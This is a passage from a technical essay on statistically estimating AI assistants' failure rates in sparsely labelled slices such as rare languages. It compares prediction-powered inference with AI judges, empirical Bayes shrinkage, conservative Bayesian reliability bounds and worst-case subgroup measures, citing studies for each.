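*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a method that combines a separate correction, which is noisy, with a shared one, which is biased, in a way that avoids the bias. To estimate a quantity for L, the method uses the labels from all the other slices to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels. It applies this curve to every score in L, then runs PPI with the converted scores, using only L's own labels for the correction. If L is unlike the other slices, the converted scores will be poor and the interval wide, but the correction still removes the bias.

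Only some kinds of sharing help. Suppose data from the other languages show that the judge's scores are 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from every score in L lowers both the judge's average and its measured error on L's labels by 3 points, so the two changes cancel. Rescaling doesn't help either, because doubling every score halves the best slope. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that no linear conversion can reduce the variance once each slice has its best slope, because a linear conversion leaves the squared correlation unchanged.

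A curve can fit the relationship between scores and failure rates better than a straight line, for example when the failure rate is about 2% for all scores from 0 to 70 and climbs steeply above 70. If $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the labels that the best curve explains, converting the scores with a good curve replaces the factor $1-r^2$ with $1-R^2$. A curve offers no improvement when the judge answers only pass or fail, because a straight line fits any two points exactly.

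The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the best slope, but estimating it accurately requires many labels. With 20 labels, the slope is a rough estimate, and a scale learned from other slices could still be useful.

Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to an audit of how chatbots answered questions about the 2024 US presidential election. They tested whether the answers changed in substance when the user first stated a race or a party, for example by writing "I am a Democrat." Each of the 72 tasks compared two such openings on one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.0 Pro), using 186 questions. For 40 questions per task, about five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, which gave about 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, rated the answer pairs for all 186 questions.

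The curve learned from other tasks gave the narrowest intervals. A second version, which mixes in a curve fitted to the task's own labels, gave intervals closer to that width as the number of labels grew. Nobody knows the true averages for the 146 questions without human ratings, so this part of the study can't show whether the narrower intervals were still accurate.

To check accuracy, Emmenegger and colleagues treated GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge. The shared curve again had the lowest error. But with few labels, tuning the slope made every method's intervals too narrow, because the same labels were used to set the slope and to measure the remaining error. Fixing the slope at 1 improved coverage and reduced accuracy only slightly when the curve was good, so the human audit used no tuning.

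The audit's conditions favored the shared curve because all 72 tasks used the same questions, rating scale and judge. In simulations where the curves differed greatly between tasks, the shared curve lost much of its advantage and the mixed version did better, though the mixed version needs more labels. A judge's errors in L might well follow a different curve from its errors in English.

### Shrinking toward the judge

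Emmenegger and colleagues keep each estimate unbiased. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, accept some bias in return for lower total error, as in the second view. They compute a tuned PPI estimate for every slice and then move it toward the judge's uncorrected average for that slice, $\bar f_i$:

$$\hat\theta_i = g_i\,\hat\theta_i^{\text{tuned}} + (1-g_i)\,\bar f_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\omega}{\omega+V_i} .$$

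Here $V_i$ is the variance of the tuned estimate. This is the Fay–Herriot formula with the judge's average in place of the regression's prediction. The number $\omega$ replaces the between-slice variance and reflects how far the judge's averages tend to be from the truth. Li and Ignatiadis choose it by minimizing an estimate of total squared error that doesn't require the true values, much as *SureMap* does. Their version also accounts for both parts of the formula using the same judge's scores.

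They tested the method by estimating the average star ratings of 200 food products on Amazon, using a language model to predict the stars from each review's text. In another test, they used an image model to help estimate the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups. In both tests, 20% of the cases had labels. The table gives mean squared error as a multiple of the direct estimate's.

| Data and predictor | Predictor's average alone | Tuned PPI | Shrinkage | Slices closer to the truth than with direct estimates |
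|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, general model | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 71% |
| Reviews, model trained on other products' reviews | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Galaxies | 3.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 67% |

In the second row, PPI's correction made the averages less accurate. The specially trained model was already nearly right on average for each product, so the correction removed very little bias and added noise. Shrinkage did well with this model and with the two worse ones because the data determine $\omega$.

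For a fifth to a third of the slices, though, the direct estimate was at least as close to the truth. Li and Ignatiadis had not yet developed intervals for the method. The slices were also large, since they were the 200 products with the most reviews, and each had roughly 40 to 180 labels. The fewer labels a slice has, the more the formula relies on the judge's raw average. If the judge is accurate in 19 languages but misses most failures in L, $\omega$ will be small and the estimate for L will be close to the judge's wrong estimate.

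### Thirty-four task types and 63 slices of traffic

Kawano and colleagues combine PPI with the full Fay–Herriot model, and they tested each part separately. They use the predictions in two ways. First, tuned PPI uses them to make each slice's direct estimate more precise, with one slope fitted to the labels from all slices. Second, the average prediction for each slice is a predictor in the Fay–Herriot regression, and the model shrinks the direct estimates toward the regression's fitted values. Another version adds a taxonomy, so that the estimate for a task type draws most on data from other types in the same benchmark.

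Their first test estimated the accuracy of one language model, Phi-4, on each of 34 types of question, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. They drew 932 labels, about 27 per type, and repeated the draw 100 times. The predictions came from earlier models' results on the same questions rather than from an AI judge. One prediction was whether a model specialized in mathematics had answered correctly, another was whether a small general model had, and the third was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

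| Method | Mathematics model, correlation 0.31 | General model, correlation 0.33 | Share of earlier models, correlation 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on direct estimates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Fay–Herriot on tuned PPI | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same with a taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With either weak predictor, plain PPI was clearly worse than using no predictor. Tuning fixed this by reducing the slope to about a third, but the result was hardly better than the direct estimate. With the strong predictor and the taxonomy, the error was 5.9 points, close to the error of about 5.5 points that direct estimates reached with twice as many labels.

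Borrowing alone reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points, using a Fay–Herriot model without predictors, which shrinks every task type toward the same average. The task types evidently differed so much in difficulty that their overall average was a poor guide to any one of them. With the strong predictor, replacing the direct estimates with tuned PPI lowered the error to 7.2. The largest single gain came from adding the predictor's average for each type, which reflects how hard that type was for earlier models and lowered the error to 6.1. Adding the taxonomy lowered it to 5.9.

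A predictor's correlation with individual labels was a poor guide to how useful its averages were in the regression. The mathematics model and the general model had almost the same correlation, but the general model's averages were much more useful. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages misrepresented the difficulty of whole groups of task types. The taxonomy corrected much of this because the error was similar within each benchmark. Two equally accurate AI judges could differ in the same way if one is unreliable in a whole family of languages.

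Tuned PPI also reduced the error less than the formula above predicts. With a correlation of 0.61, the error should have fallen to about 6.5 points, but it was 7.4. This is probably because much of the correlation reflects differences between easy and hard task types, while PPI can use only the correlation within each type. For the same reason, an evaluator who measures a judge's correlation over all languages together would overestimate how useful the judge is in L.

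Averaged over task types, coverage of the 95% intervals was between 93% and 95% for every method in the table. The scoring left out any type whose sampled labels all agreed, because its estimated variance would have been zero. This excluded fewer than one type per sample on average, but it would have excluded M.

The second test treated PRISM as the traffic of a deployed service and estimated users' average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100. The 63 slices were combinations of 21 language models and three types of conversation, with about 108 labels per slice. The judge was GPT-5 nano, whose scores correlated only weakly with individual ratings (0.40) but very strongly with the slices' averages (0.93).

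When the judge was the only predictor, tuned PPI reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 2.4 points. The Fay–Herriot model reduced it to 2.3, and the taxonomy reduced it to 1.9. Kawano and colleagues then added three predictors for each response: its length, whether it answered the opening message, and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. The error fell to 1.5 without the taxonomy and 1.7 with it. The taxonomy helped when the predictors were weak but slightly increased the error when they were strong. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the taxonomy will help, so Kawano and colleagues also propose a score for choosing among the methods.

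In one sample, in the quarter of slices where direct estimates were least precise, intervals averaged 15 points wide for direct estimates, 12 for tuned PPI with all the predictors, and 7 for the Fay–Herriot model with the same predictors. These slices also had some of the lowest satisfaction, so a developer would most want the extra precision there.

Much of the gain probably came from the users' choices rather than the AI judge. Users rated the responses they preferred about 28 points higher than the others, while the judge's scores differed by only about 5 points. A service that never offers a choice of responses would lack this predictor. Other signals, such as whether the user repeated the question or gave up, might partly replace it.

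### Synthetic test cases

When a language has few real conversations, even unlabeled ones, an evaluator can have a language model write some. She might generate 10,000 conversations in L, run the assistant on them, and have a judge grade the results. Like PPI, this supplements a few labels with data that are easy to produce, but its guarantee is weaker. In PPI, the judge grades real cases from the slice, and the labeled cases are a random sample of them, so the evaluator can use the labels to measure the judge's error. Synthetic conversations may differ from real ones in subject, dialect or difficulty, and labels for real conversations can't correct for that difference.

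Suppose the assistant fails in 8% of real conversations in L but 4% of synthetic ones, because the generator writes cleaner sentences than people do. Even with perfect grading, 10,000 synthetic conversations would give a 95% interval from about 3.6% to 4.4%, which excludes the true 8%. The evaluator could correct the synthetic failure rate by adding the difference between the rate among her 20 real labels and the synthetic rate, but the synthetic rate would then cancel out and leave the direct estimate of 15%.

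Synthetic cases can also replace the missing ungraded conversations in PPI. This biases the estimate by the difference between the judge's average scores on synthetic and real cases. Checking that difference requires many real conversations, and an evaluator who had those wouldn't need the synthetic ones. In the hospital example, synthetic records of Hispanic women over 80 could reflect only what the generator had learned from the six real patients and from other people. Using them would amount to borrowing from other slices without estimating how much the slices differ.

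A sounder use is to generate test cases in all 20 languages by the same procedure and enter each language's synthetic failure rate as a predictor in a Fay–Herriot model. The trusted labels then show how closely synthetic rates track real ones across languages. If the match is poor, the estimated between-slice variance is large and the model gives the synthetic rates little weight. Synthetic cases also help find individual failures, since a dangerous answer to an invented but realistic question is still a fault the developer can fix, but they can't show how often real users in L encounter such failures.

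## Fourth view: assume the worst the evidence permits

Shrinkage and AI judges are both meant to produce estimates that are close to the truth on average. Engineers who assess aircraft controls or nuclear shutdown systems instead look for a bound that holds under the least favorable assumptions consistent with what they know, because approving a dangerous system can do far more harm than delaying a safe one. If even that bound is acceptable, they can approve the system without settling which assumptions are true.

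### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

One requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

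They then asked what a test of $t_0$ hours without a failure shows about the future. If failures occur at a constant rate, and the observer starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A clean test of 1,000 hours therefore gives only even odds of another 1,000 clean hours, and getting even odds of a billion clean hours would take a billion clean hours of testing. By the same reasoning, Language M's 20 conversations without a failure give even odds that the next 21 will also be clean.

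An observer who starts out more optimistic can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength comes from the initial optimism. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours in a test without failing. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, an observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that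 handles one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing.

AI assistants partly fit this exception, because an evaluator can run thousands of test conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, and for an assistant that requires a trusted label. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3 million labeled conversations without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Each language would need its own set of conversations.

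Combining safeguards may not lower the worst-case failure rate. Suppose that an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and that a filter usually misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two err independently, dangerous advice reaches a user in one conversation in a million. In the worst case, the filter misses every dangerous answer this assistant gives, so dangerous advice still reaches a user in one conversation in 1,000.

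Butler and Finelli show that feasible tests cannot establish that failures are independent at such low failure rates, and tests at higher rates have contradicted it. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. A rare language may likewise be hard for both the assistant and its filter.

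These arguments do not rule out measuring failure rates in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that assessors can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing can readily check a limit of 5% or 10% for language M, but with only 20 conversations, the conclusion still depends heavily on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

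### The least favorable prior

A Bayesian analysis normally requires a complete prior distribution, and few evaluators could defend one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the part they can defend. It then considers every prior that fits this partial belief and reports the one that makes the conclusion weakest. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) writes the result for $n$ cases without a failure as

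$$\inf_{\text{priors}} \Pr(\theta\le b \mid n \text{ cases without failure}),$$

the lowest confidence that any admissible prior gives to a failure rate of at most $b$.

Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that M's failure rate is at most 0.5%, and specifies nothing else about her prior. How sure can she be, after 20 conversations without a failure, that the rate is at most 5%? The result supports each failure rate $\theta$ in proportion to $(1-\theta)^{20}$, so it supports lower rates more. The least favorable prior gives rates of at most 5% as little support as possible and higher rates as much as possible.

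The 90% has to lie somewhere between 0% and 0.5%, and it gains least at exactly 0.5%. The other 10% can lie anywhere above that. Between 0.5% and 5% it would count in M's favor, and far above 5% the clean conversations would nearly rule it out. It does the most damage just above 5%. The confidence is then

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.995^{20}}{0.9\times 0.995^{20}+0.1\times 0.95^{20}} = \frac{0.814}{0.814+0.036}\approx 95.8\%.$$

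No prior that fits the evaluator's belief gives a lower figure. She doesn't have to think that M's rate is either 0.5% or just over 5%. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that such a prior is a cautious reading of the evidence for one purpose. They prove that when an evaluator assigns probabilities to several ranges, the worst case always puts each range's probability at a single point, so she only has to search for a few points instead of searching infinitely many distributions.

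The 95.8% comes more from the initial belief than from the 20 conversations, which multiply the odds by $(0.995/0.95)^{20}$, or about 2.5, whatever the odds were before. The table shows how much the initial belief matters.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.5% | Confidence after 20 clean conversations that it is at most 5% | 95% upper bound on the rate | Clean conversations needed for 99% confidence that it is at most 5% |
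|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.6% | 14.1% | 100 |
| 80% | 91.0% | 8.0% | 70 |
| 90% | 95.8% | 4.1% | 52 |
| 95% | 98.0% | 0.5% | 36 |

If the initial confidence is 50%, the upper bound is about the same as the 13.9% from M's labels alone. If it is 95%, the bound is 0.5%, which the evaluator could have claimed without any testing.

The 90% could come from the assistant's record in other languages. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If the assistant had met the 0.5% standard in all of eight other languages, the chance for M would be 90%. This is borrowing again, so it assumes that M resembles those eight. In the example of 20 languages, borrowing would count against the 90%, because the beta-binomial model gives a new language less than a 1% chance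 of a rate as low as 0.5%. An evaluator who claims 90% for M would need strong evidence of another kind.

The result is also conservative only for the claim in question. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior can be cautious for one claim and not for another. Suppose the evaluator instead wants to know the chance that M's next 20 conversations will all be clean. The least favorable prior now puts the 10% at a failure rate of about 4.0%, and the chance is at least 88%. A higher rate would make future failures more likely, but the 20 clean conversations already observed would count more strongly against it.

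Clean conversations can't add support for some claims. If the evaluator asks whether the failure rate is at most 0.5%, the worst case puts the other 10% of her probability just above that limit, where clean conversations are almost exactly as likely as at the limit itself. Her guaranteed confidence therefore stays at 90% whether she sees 20 clean conversations or 20,000.

A single failure has an even more drastic effect. Her belief allows the whole 90% probability to lie at a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. Her guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 5% therefore drops from 95.8% to zero. She can prevent this by setting a lower bound as well. If she is 90% sure that the rate is between 0.1% and 0.5%, one failure in 20 leaves a guaranteed confidence of about 32%.

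All these figures assume that the conversations are independent. If M's 20 conversations came from four users and provided only as much evidence as about nine independent ones, the 95.8% would fall to about 93%. Salako and Muhammad report that, in earlier work with a model that allows correlated results, small departures from independence significantly affected conservative claims.

### Ranges of priors for language models

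An evaluator can also keep a familiar type of prior and vary its settings. The beta-binomial model for M used an average failure rate of 5% and gave it the weight of 52 earlier conversations. If she would accept any average from 2% to 10% and any weight from 20 to 100 conversations, M's estimate ranges from 1.0% to 8.3%, and L's from 4.2% to 12.5%. With a limit of 10%, M's estimate is below the limit under every prior in the range, but whether L's is below it depends on which prior she picks.

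Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build this idea into a model with several levels, which they call HIP-LLM. It divides a model's use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python tasks. Within each domain, the subdomains follow a beta-binomial model. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the failure rate in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the overall rate is

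$$\theta = \sum_i W_i\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}.$$

The mean and precision of each domain's beta distribution have their own priors, and the evaluator gives ranges for the settings of those priors. The software repeats the analysis for many settings within these ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. The weights $\Omega_{ij}$ and $W_i$ are the shares of use in each subdomain and domain. They can be fixed or have their own distributions when future use is uncertain.

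The estimate for a subdomain uses data from other subdomains in the same domain, but not from other domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law, for example, draw on largely separate skills, so failures in one are weak evidence about failures in the other. An evaluator who disagrees can put both under a larger domain.

The weights can matter more than the priors. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on a harder one. If the harder kind of question makes up 10% of use, these scores imply an overall failure rate in reading of about 13%. If it makes up 90%, the rate is about 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change raises the rate only from about 11% to 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they took their main weights from the sizes of the test sets. Their overall figures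 therefore describe a hypothetical mix of users.

They also ran simulations with a known overall failure rate of 41.4%. In the smaller one, with 100 to 1,000 cases per subdomain and the correct weights, the medians under different priors ranged from 41.8% to 42.6%, all above the true rate. The widest 90% interval, from 39.0% to 45.5%, included the true rate. The range of medians reflects only differences among priors, so an evaluator who treats it as a bound on the failure rate would overlook sampling error. In the larger simulation, two of the published ranges of medians lie entirely outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results can't support the method. Neither simulation included slices with as few as 20 cases.

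Choosing the ranges is also difficult. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate a belief that a model succeeds 80% to 90% of the time into a set of beta distributions whose first parameter ranges from 8 to 18 and whose second ranges from 2 to 4. But those ranges also allow 8 and 4 together, which gives an average success rate of only 67%. Evaluators should check such extreme combinations, because a bound over a set of priors is only as sound as the set.

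### Groups that nobody has named

HIP-LLM requires a list of subdomains, and the worst-served users may belong to a group that nobody listed, such as older people who ask about medicines in a regional dialect. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how high the average failure rate could be in any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of all cases. The evaluator chooses the attributes $Z$ that can define a group, such as age, language and topic. If $\mu(Z)$ is the failure rate among cases with attributes $Z$, the answer is

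$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q\,:\,\text{share}\,\ge\,\alpha} E_Q[\mu(Z)],$$

where $Q$ stands for a possible group. The worst group simply consists of the cases with the highest values of $\mu(Z)$, added in order until they make up a share $\alpha$. Finance has a measure of the same form, called conditional value-at-risk, for the average loss in the worst outcomes.

Suppose an assistant fails 30% of the time in 2% of its traffic, 15% of the time in another 8%, and 3% of the time in the rest. Its overall failure rate is 4.5%.

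| Smallest group considered | Highest possible average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% of traffic | 30% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 4.5% |

An evaluator can also start from an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest group size that meets it. With a limit of 10%, that size is about 21% of traffic. Every group at least that large is within the limit, however anyone defines it from these attributes, but a smaller group may exceed it. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness.

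If a group could consist of any cases, the worst one would contain every failure. An assistant that fails 5% of the time overall could then fail 50% of the time in a group with a tenth of the traffic and 100% of the time in one with a twentieth. The attributes rule out such artificial groups. Li and colleagues illustrate the choice of $\alpha$ with data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to predict. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set $\alpha$ to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

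Each case shows only whether the system failed, not $\mu(Z)$ itself, so the method fits a regression to some of the cases to estimate it. It then uses the regression to find the worst group among the other cases, and corrects the estimate with the actual failures there. This works best for large groups. Li and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error that are inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so the limit is 20 times as large for groups with 1% of the traffic as for groups with 20%. The regression may also miss a rare language's high failure rate if it has only a few cases to learn from, and taking the worst case over groups doesn't necessarily account for that error.

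### What a loose bound is good for

Critics of worst-case methods say the bounds are often too loose to guide a decision. A bound of 50% or 100% for a small group does not help a developer choose between systems. Even an accurate worst-case figure can mislead. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, points out that the best achievable performance differs among groups of patients. The group with the highest error rate may have the least predictable illness, and a better model might not help it much.

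Defenders reply that a loose bound correctly reflects how little anyone knows. Littlewood and Strigini blame the "paucity of evidence" and doubt that better statistics could overcome it. The defenders are right about what the bound means, but their reply doesn't help a developer who has to decide this week whether to launch in M.

The bound is most useful when the developer can change the decision. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants under which assessors may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers therefore have to add separate safety mechanisms so that the plant doesn't depend on a lower rate. A developer could similarly launch in M for everyday questions and send medical ones to a person until it has more labels.

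Where no such option exists, caution also does harm, and it does so in the slices with the fewest labels. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% in both English and M could easily pass a 5% limit in English, where labels are plentiful, and be barred in M for lack of evidence. M's speakers might then turn to something worse. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that, because human surgeons also make mistakes, a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. A developer deciding whether to launch in M should compare the worst case if it launches with the worst case if M's speakers are left with what they have now.

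## Is the rare slice like the others?

Borrowing data from the other 19 languages cuts the width of L's interval from 35 points to 10 by assuming that L's failure rate comes from the same distribution as theirs. If L is a different kind of language, the narrow interval may miss its true failure rate. The first two views disagree mainly about whether L is like the others, and more labels from the other 19 languages can't settle that.

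### What exchangeability asks

Exchangeability concerns what the evaluator knows before she sees any labels. Suppose she writes down what she expects of the 20 failure rates, and someone then shuffles the languages' names. If her expectations would stay the same, the rates are exchangeable for her. In the Fay–Herriot model, the requirement applies only to $v_i$, the part of each rate that the regression doesn't explain:

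$$p(v_1,\dots,v_{20}) = p(v_{\pi(1)},\dots,v_{\pi(20)}) \quad\text{for every reordering } \pi .$$

The languages can still differ a great deal, as long as she has no advance reason to expect L's rate to be higher or lower than the regression predicts.

Rarity may itself be a reason to expect a slice to differ from the others. A language with few test conversations often has little text on the web, so the model had little to learn from, and accuracy on Chen and Jumelet's grammar test was much lower in such languages. The connection isn't strict, since a language may be rare in traffic only because few of its speakers use the product. But where it holds, the slices with the fewest labels also fail most often, and shrinkage moves their estimates furthest.

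Suppose ten common languages have 500 labels each and a typical failure rate of 3%, while ten rare ones have 20 labels each and a typical rate of 7%. The evaluator overlooks this difference and shrinks all twenty estimates toward 5%, assuming a between-slice standard deviation of 3 points. The estimate for a typical common language averages 3.2%, close to its true rate, but the estimate for a typical rare language averages 5.5%, which makes the system look more reliable in that language than it is.

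Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this problem in estimates of how well children from poor families in each US neighborhood do as adults. Neighborhoods with many poor families supply more data, so their estimates are more precise, but children there also tend to have worse prospects. The noisiest estimates therefore tend to come from places with better prospects than average, and standard shrinkage pulls them too far down. For a few of the 15 measures Chen examined, picking neighborhoods by their shrunken estimates gave worse choices than picking by the raw ones.

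Chen's remedy lets both the target and the between-slice variance depend on the standard error. In simulations based on the same data, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on every measure, while standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40%. An AI evaluator could similarly add the amount of web text or the number of labels to the regression. With only 20 languages, though, the fitted relationship will be imprecise, and least certain for the rare languages, where it is needed.

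### What a wrong assumption does to L

Suppose L's true failure rate is 15%. Its shrunken estimate then averages only 7.7%, as noted earlier. The nominal 95% interval extends 5 points on either side of the estimate, so it contains 15% only if the estimate is at least 10%. That requires five or more failures in 20, which happens 17% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

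| L's true failure rate | Average shrunken estimate | How often the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| 8% | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| 12% | 6.9% | 44% |
| 15% | 7.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 1% |

Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give a general formula for normally distributed sampling errors. If a slice's true rate lies a distance $d$ from the regression's prediction, its coverage is

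$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{D}}{\sigma_v^2}+1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{D}{\sigma_v^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{D}}{\sigma_v^2}-1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{D}{\sigma_v^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $D$ the sampling variance and $\sigma_v^2$ the between-slice variance. Coverage falls fastest when $D$ is large relative to $\sigma_v^2$, which describes a slice with few labels. For L the formula gives about 5%. The exact count gives 17% because results scatter more widely at a true rate of 15% than the model assumes.

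At a true rate of 15%, the shrunken estimate is still slightly more accurate than the direct estimate, with a root mean squared error of about 7.6 points compared with 8.0. But it is too low more than 99% of the time, and readers get little warning of this from its interval. The direct estimate errs in both directions and has a wide interval.

### Why L's labels can't settle it

The evaluator's labels are only weak evidence that L differs from the other languages, because luck alone would make one or two of 20 ordinary languages look like L. Exactly three failures are about four times as likely at a failure rate of 15% as at 5%. If she thought beforehand that one language in 20 had a rate of 15% and the rest 5%, the three failures would raise her probability that L has the higher rate from 5% to only about 18%.

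The same misfit can be obvious in a large sample and hidden in a small one. To test ways of detecting misfits, *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* simulates 140 cities and gives four of them unemployment rates about 4.4 percentage points (five between-city standard deviations) away from the regression's prediction. If the prediction is 6% and the true rate is 4.4 points higher, the direct estimate for the largest of the four, which has a sample of 3,773 people, would have a standard error of about half a point, so the gap would be clear. For the smallest, which has a sample of 10, the standard error would be nearly 10 points, too large for the gap to show.

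In *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) point out that data on many slices show fairly well how large the errors from shrinkage are on average, but not which slices have the large ones. Kawano and colleagues note that errors in the model matter most in small slices, because their estimates rely most on data from other slices.

### Two promises an interval can make

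The dispute partly comes down to what "95%" means. The average coverage described earlier is one promise that an interval can make. A stronger one is coverage for every slice separately, whatever the true rates are:

$$\Pr(\theta_i \in I_i \mid \theta_1,\dots,\theta_{20}) \ge 0.95 \quad\text{for every } i .$$

If L's true rate is 15% and the other 19 languages are all close to 5%, the intervals for those 19 contain the true rate 99.7% of the time, while L's interval contains it 17% of the time. The average across all 20 languages is 95.6%, which is enough to meet the weaker guarantee.

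The published AI tests measured only average coverage, so they can't show whether the interval for a group like L missed the true value. Fogliato and colleagues took their intervals from Armstrong and colleagues' method, which is designed for average coverage.

Outside AI, Yu and Hoff (2016) measured coverage for separate groups in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, using simulated radon measurements from homes in 82 Minnesota counties. Standard hierarchical intervals averaged about 95% coverage, but individual counties ranged from 91% to 98%, with the lowest coverage in counties far from the overall mean. Even 91% is far above L's 17%, because few counties were as far from the mean as L, relative to the spread the model assumed.

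The evidence is less reassuring for proportions. In *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, Lei and Si (2025) first used a fixed prior centered on 50%. The 95% intervals contained the true proportion 81% of the time with five cases and 88% with 50, averaged over all possible true proportions. Coverage reached 95% only when the true proportion was between about 25% and 75%, and most failure rates of interest fall outside that range. An evaluator who fits the prior's center to her data will avoid much of this mismatch between the prior and the true rate in ordinary slices, but not in a slice whose failure rate is far from the others.

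Lei and Si then fitted full models to simulated COVID-19 tests from 30 ZIP codes, with about 95 tests in each. When nearby ZIP codes had similar infection rates, the hierarchical intervals had less than nominal coverage. This happened even when the model's prior had the same form as the process that generated the data.

Armstrong and colleagues defend intervals whose coverage is guaranteed only on average across slices. They argue that anyone who shrinks estimates has already accepted larger errors for some slices in return for smaller errors overall, so it is consistent to accept the same trade-off for intervals. Burris and Hoff stress that policy often targets the outlying groups. A radon survey, for example, most needs to find the counties with dangerous levels, but the intervals for those counties are the most likely to be wrong. An evaluator looking for a language that an AI system serves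 badly has the same problem.

### Better predictors, longer tails and a cap

The simplest reply from supporters of borrowing is to keep the basic model but improve the regression, so that it explains more of L's rate. For example, the earlier regression on web text moved L's estimate to about 9.5%, which is closer than 7.7% if the true rate is 15%. But the regression's apparent precision also narrows the interval, which now contains 15% only about 2% of the time. Better predictors reduce the bias, but they can also make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is still biased.

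Another option is to change the distribution of the true rates. Under a normal or beta distribution with a 3-point standard deviation, a rate of 15% is almost impossible, so a high result looks like luck. A mixture prior allows for two kinds of language. For example, 95% of languages might follow the beta distribution used earlier, while 5% belong to a high-failure group whose rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

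| Failures in 20 conversations | Estimate, beta distribution alone | Chance of belonging to the troubled group | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | 11% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 12.0% | 66% | 21.1% |

The mixture still shrinks a moderate result like L's, but it leaves an extreme one mostly unchanged. Its weakness is that the size of the troubled group is hard to estimate from 20 languages. If the evaluator sets the group's share at 20% instead of 5%, L's estimate rises from 8.8% to 11.2%, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the two shares.

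Heavy-tailed priors do something similar without specifying two groups. The global-local prior that Lei and Si tested gives each ZIP code its own scale, so one area can be far from the rest without shifting their estimates. It gave better coverage than a prior that assumed neighboring areas were similar, with slightly longer intervals, when the simulated ZIP codes varied independently. Coverage did not improve in simulations where neighboring areas really were similar.

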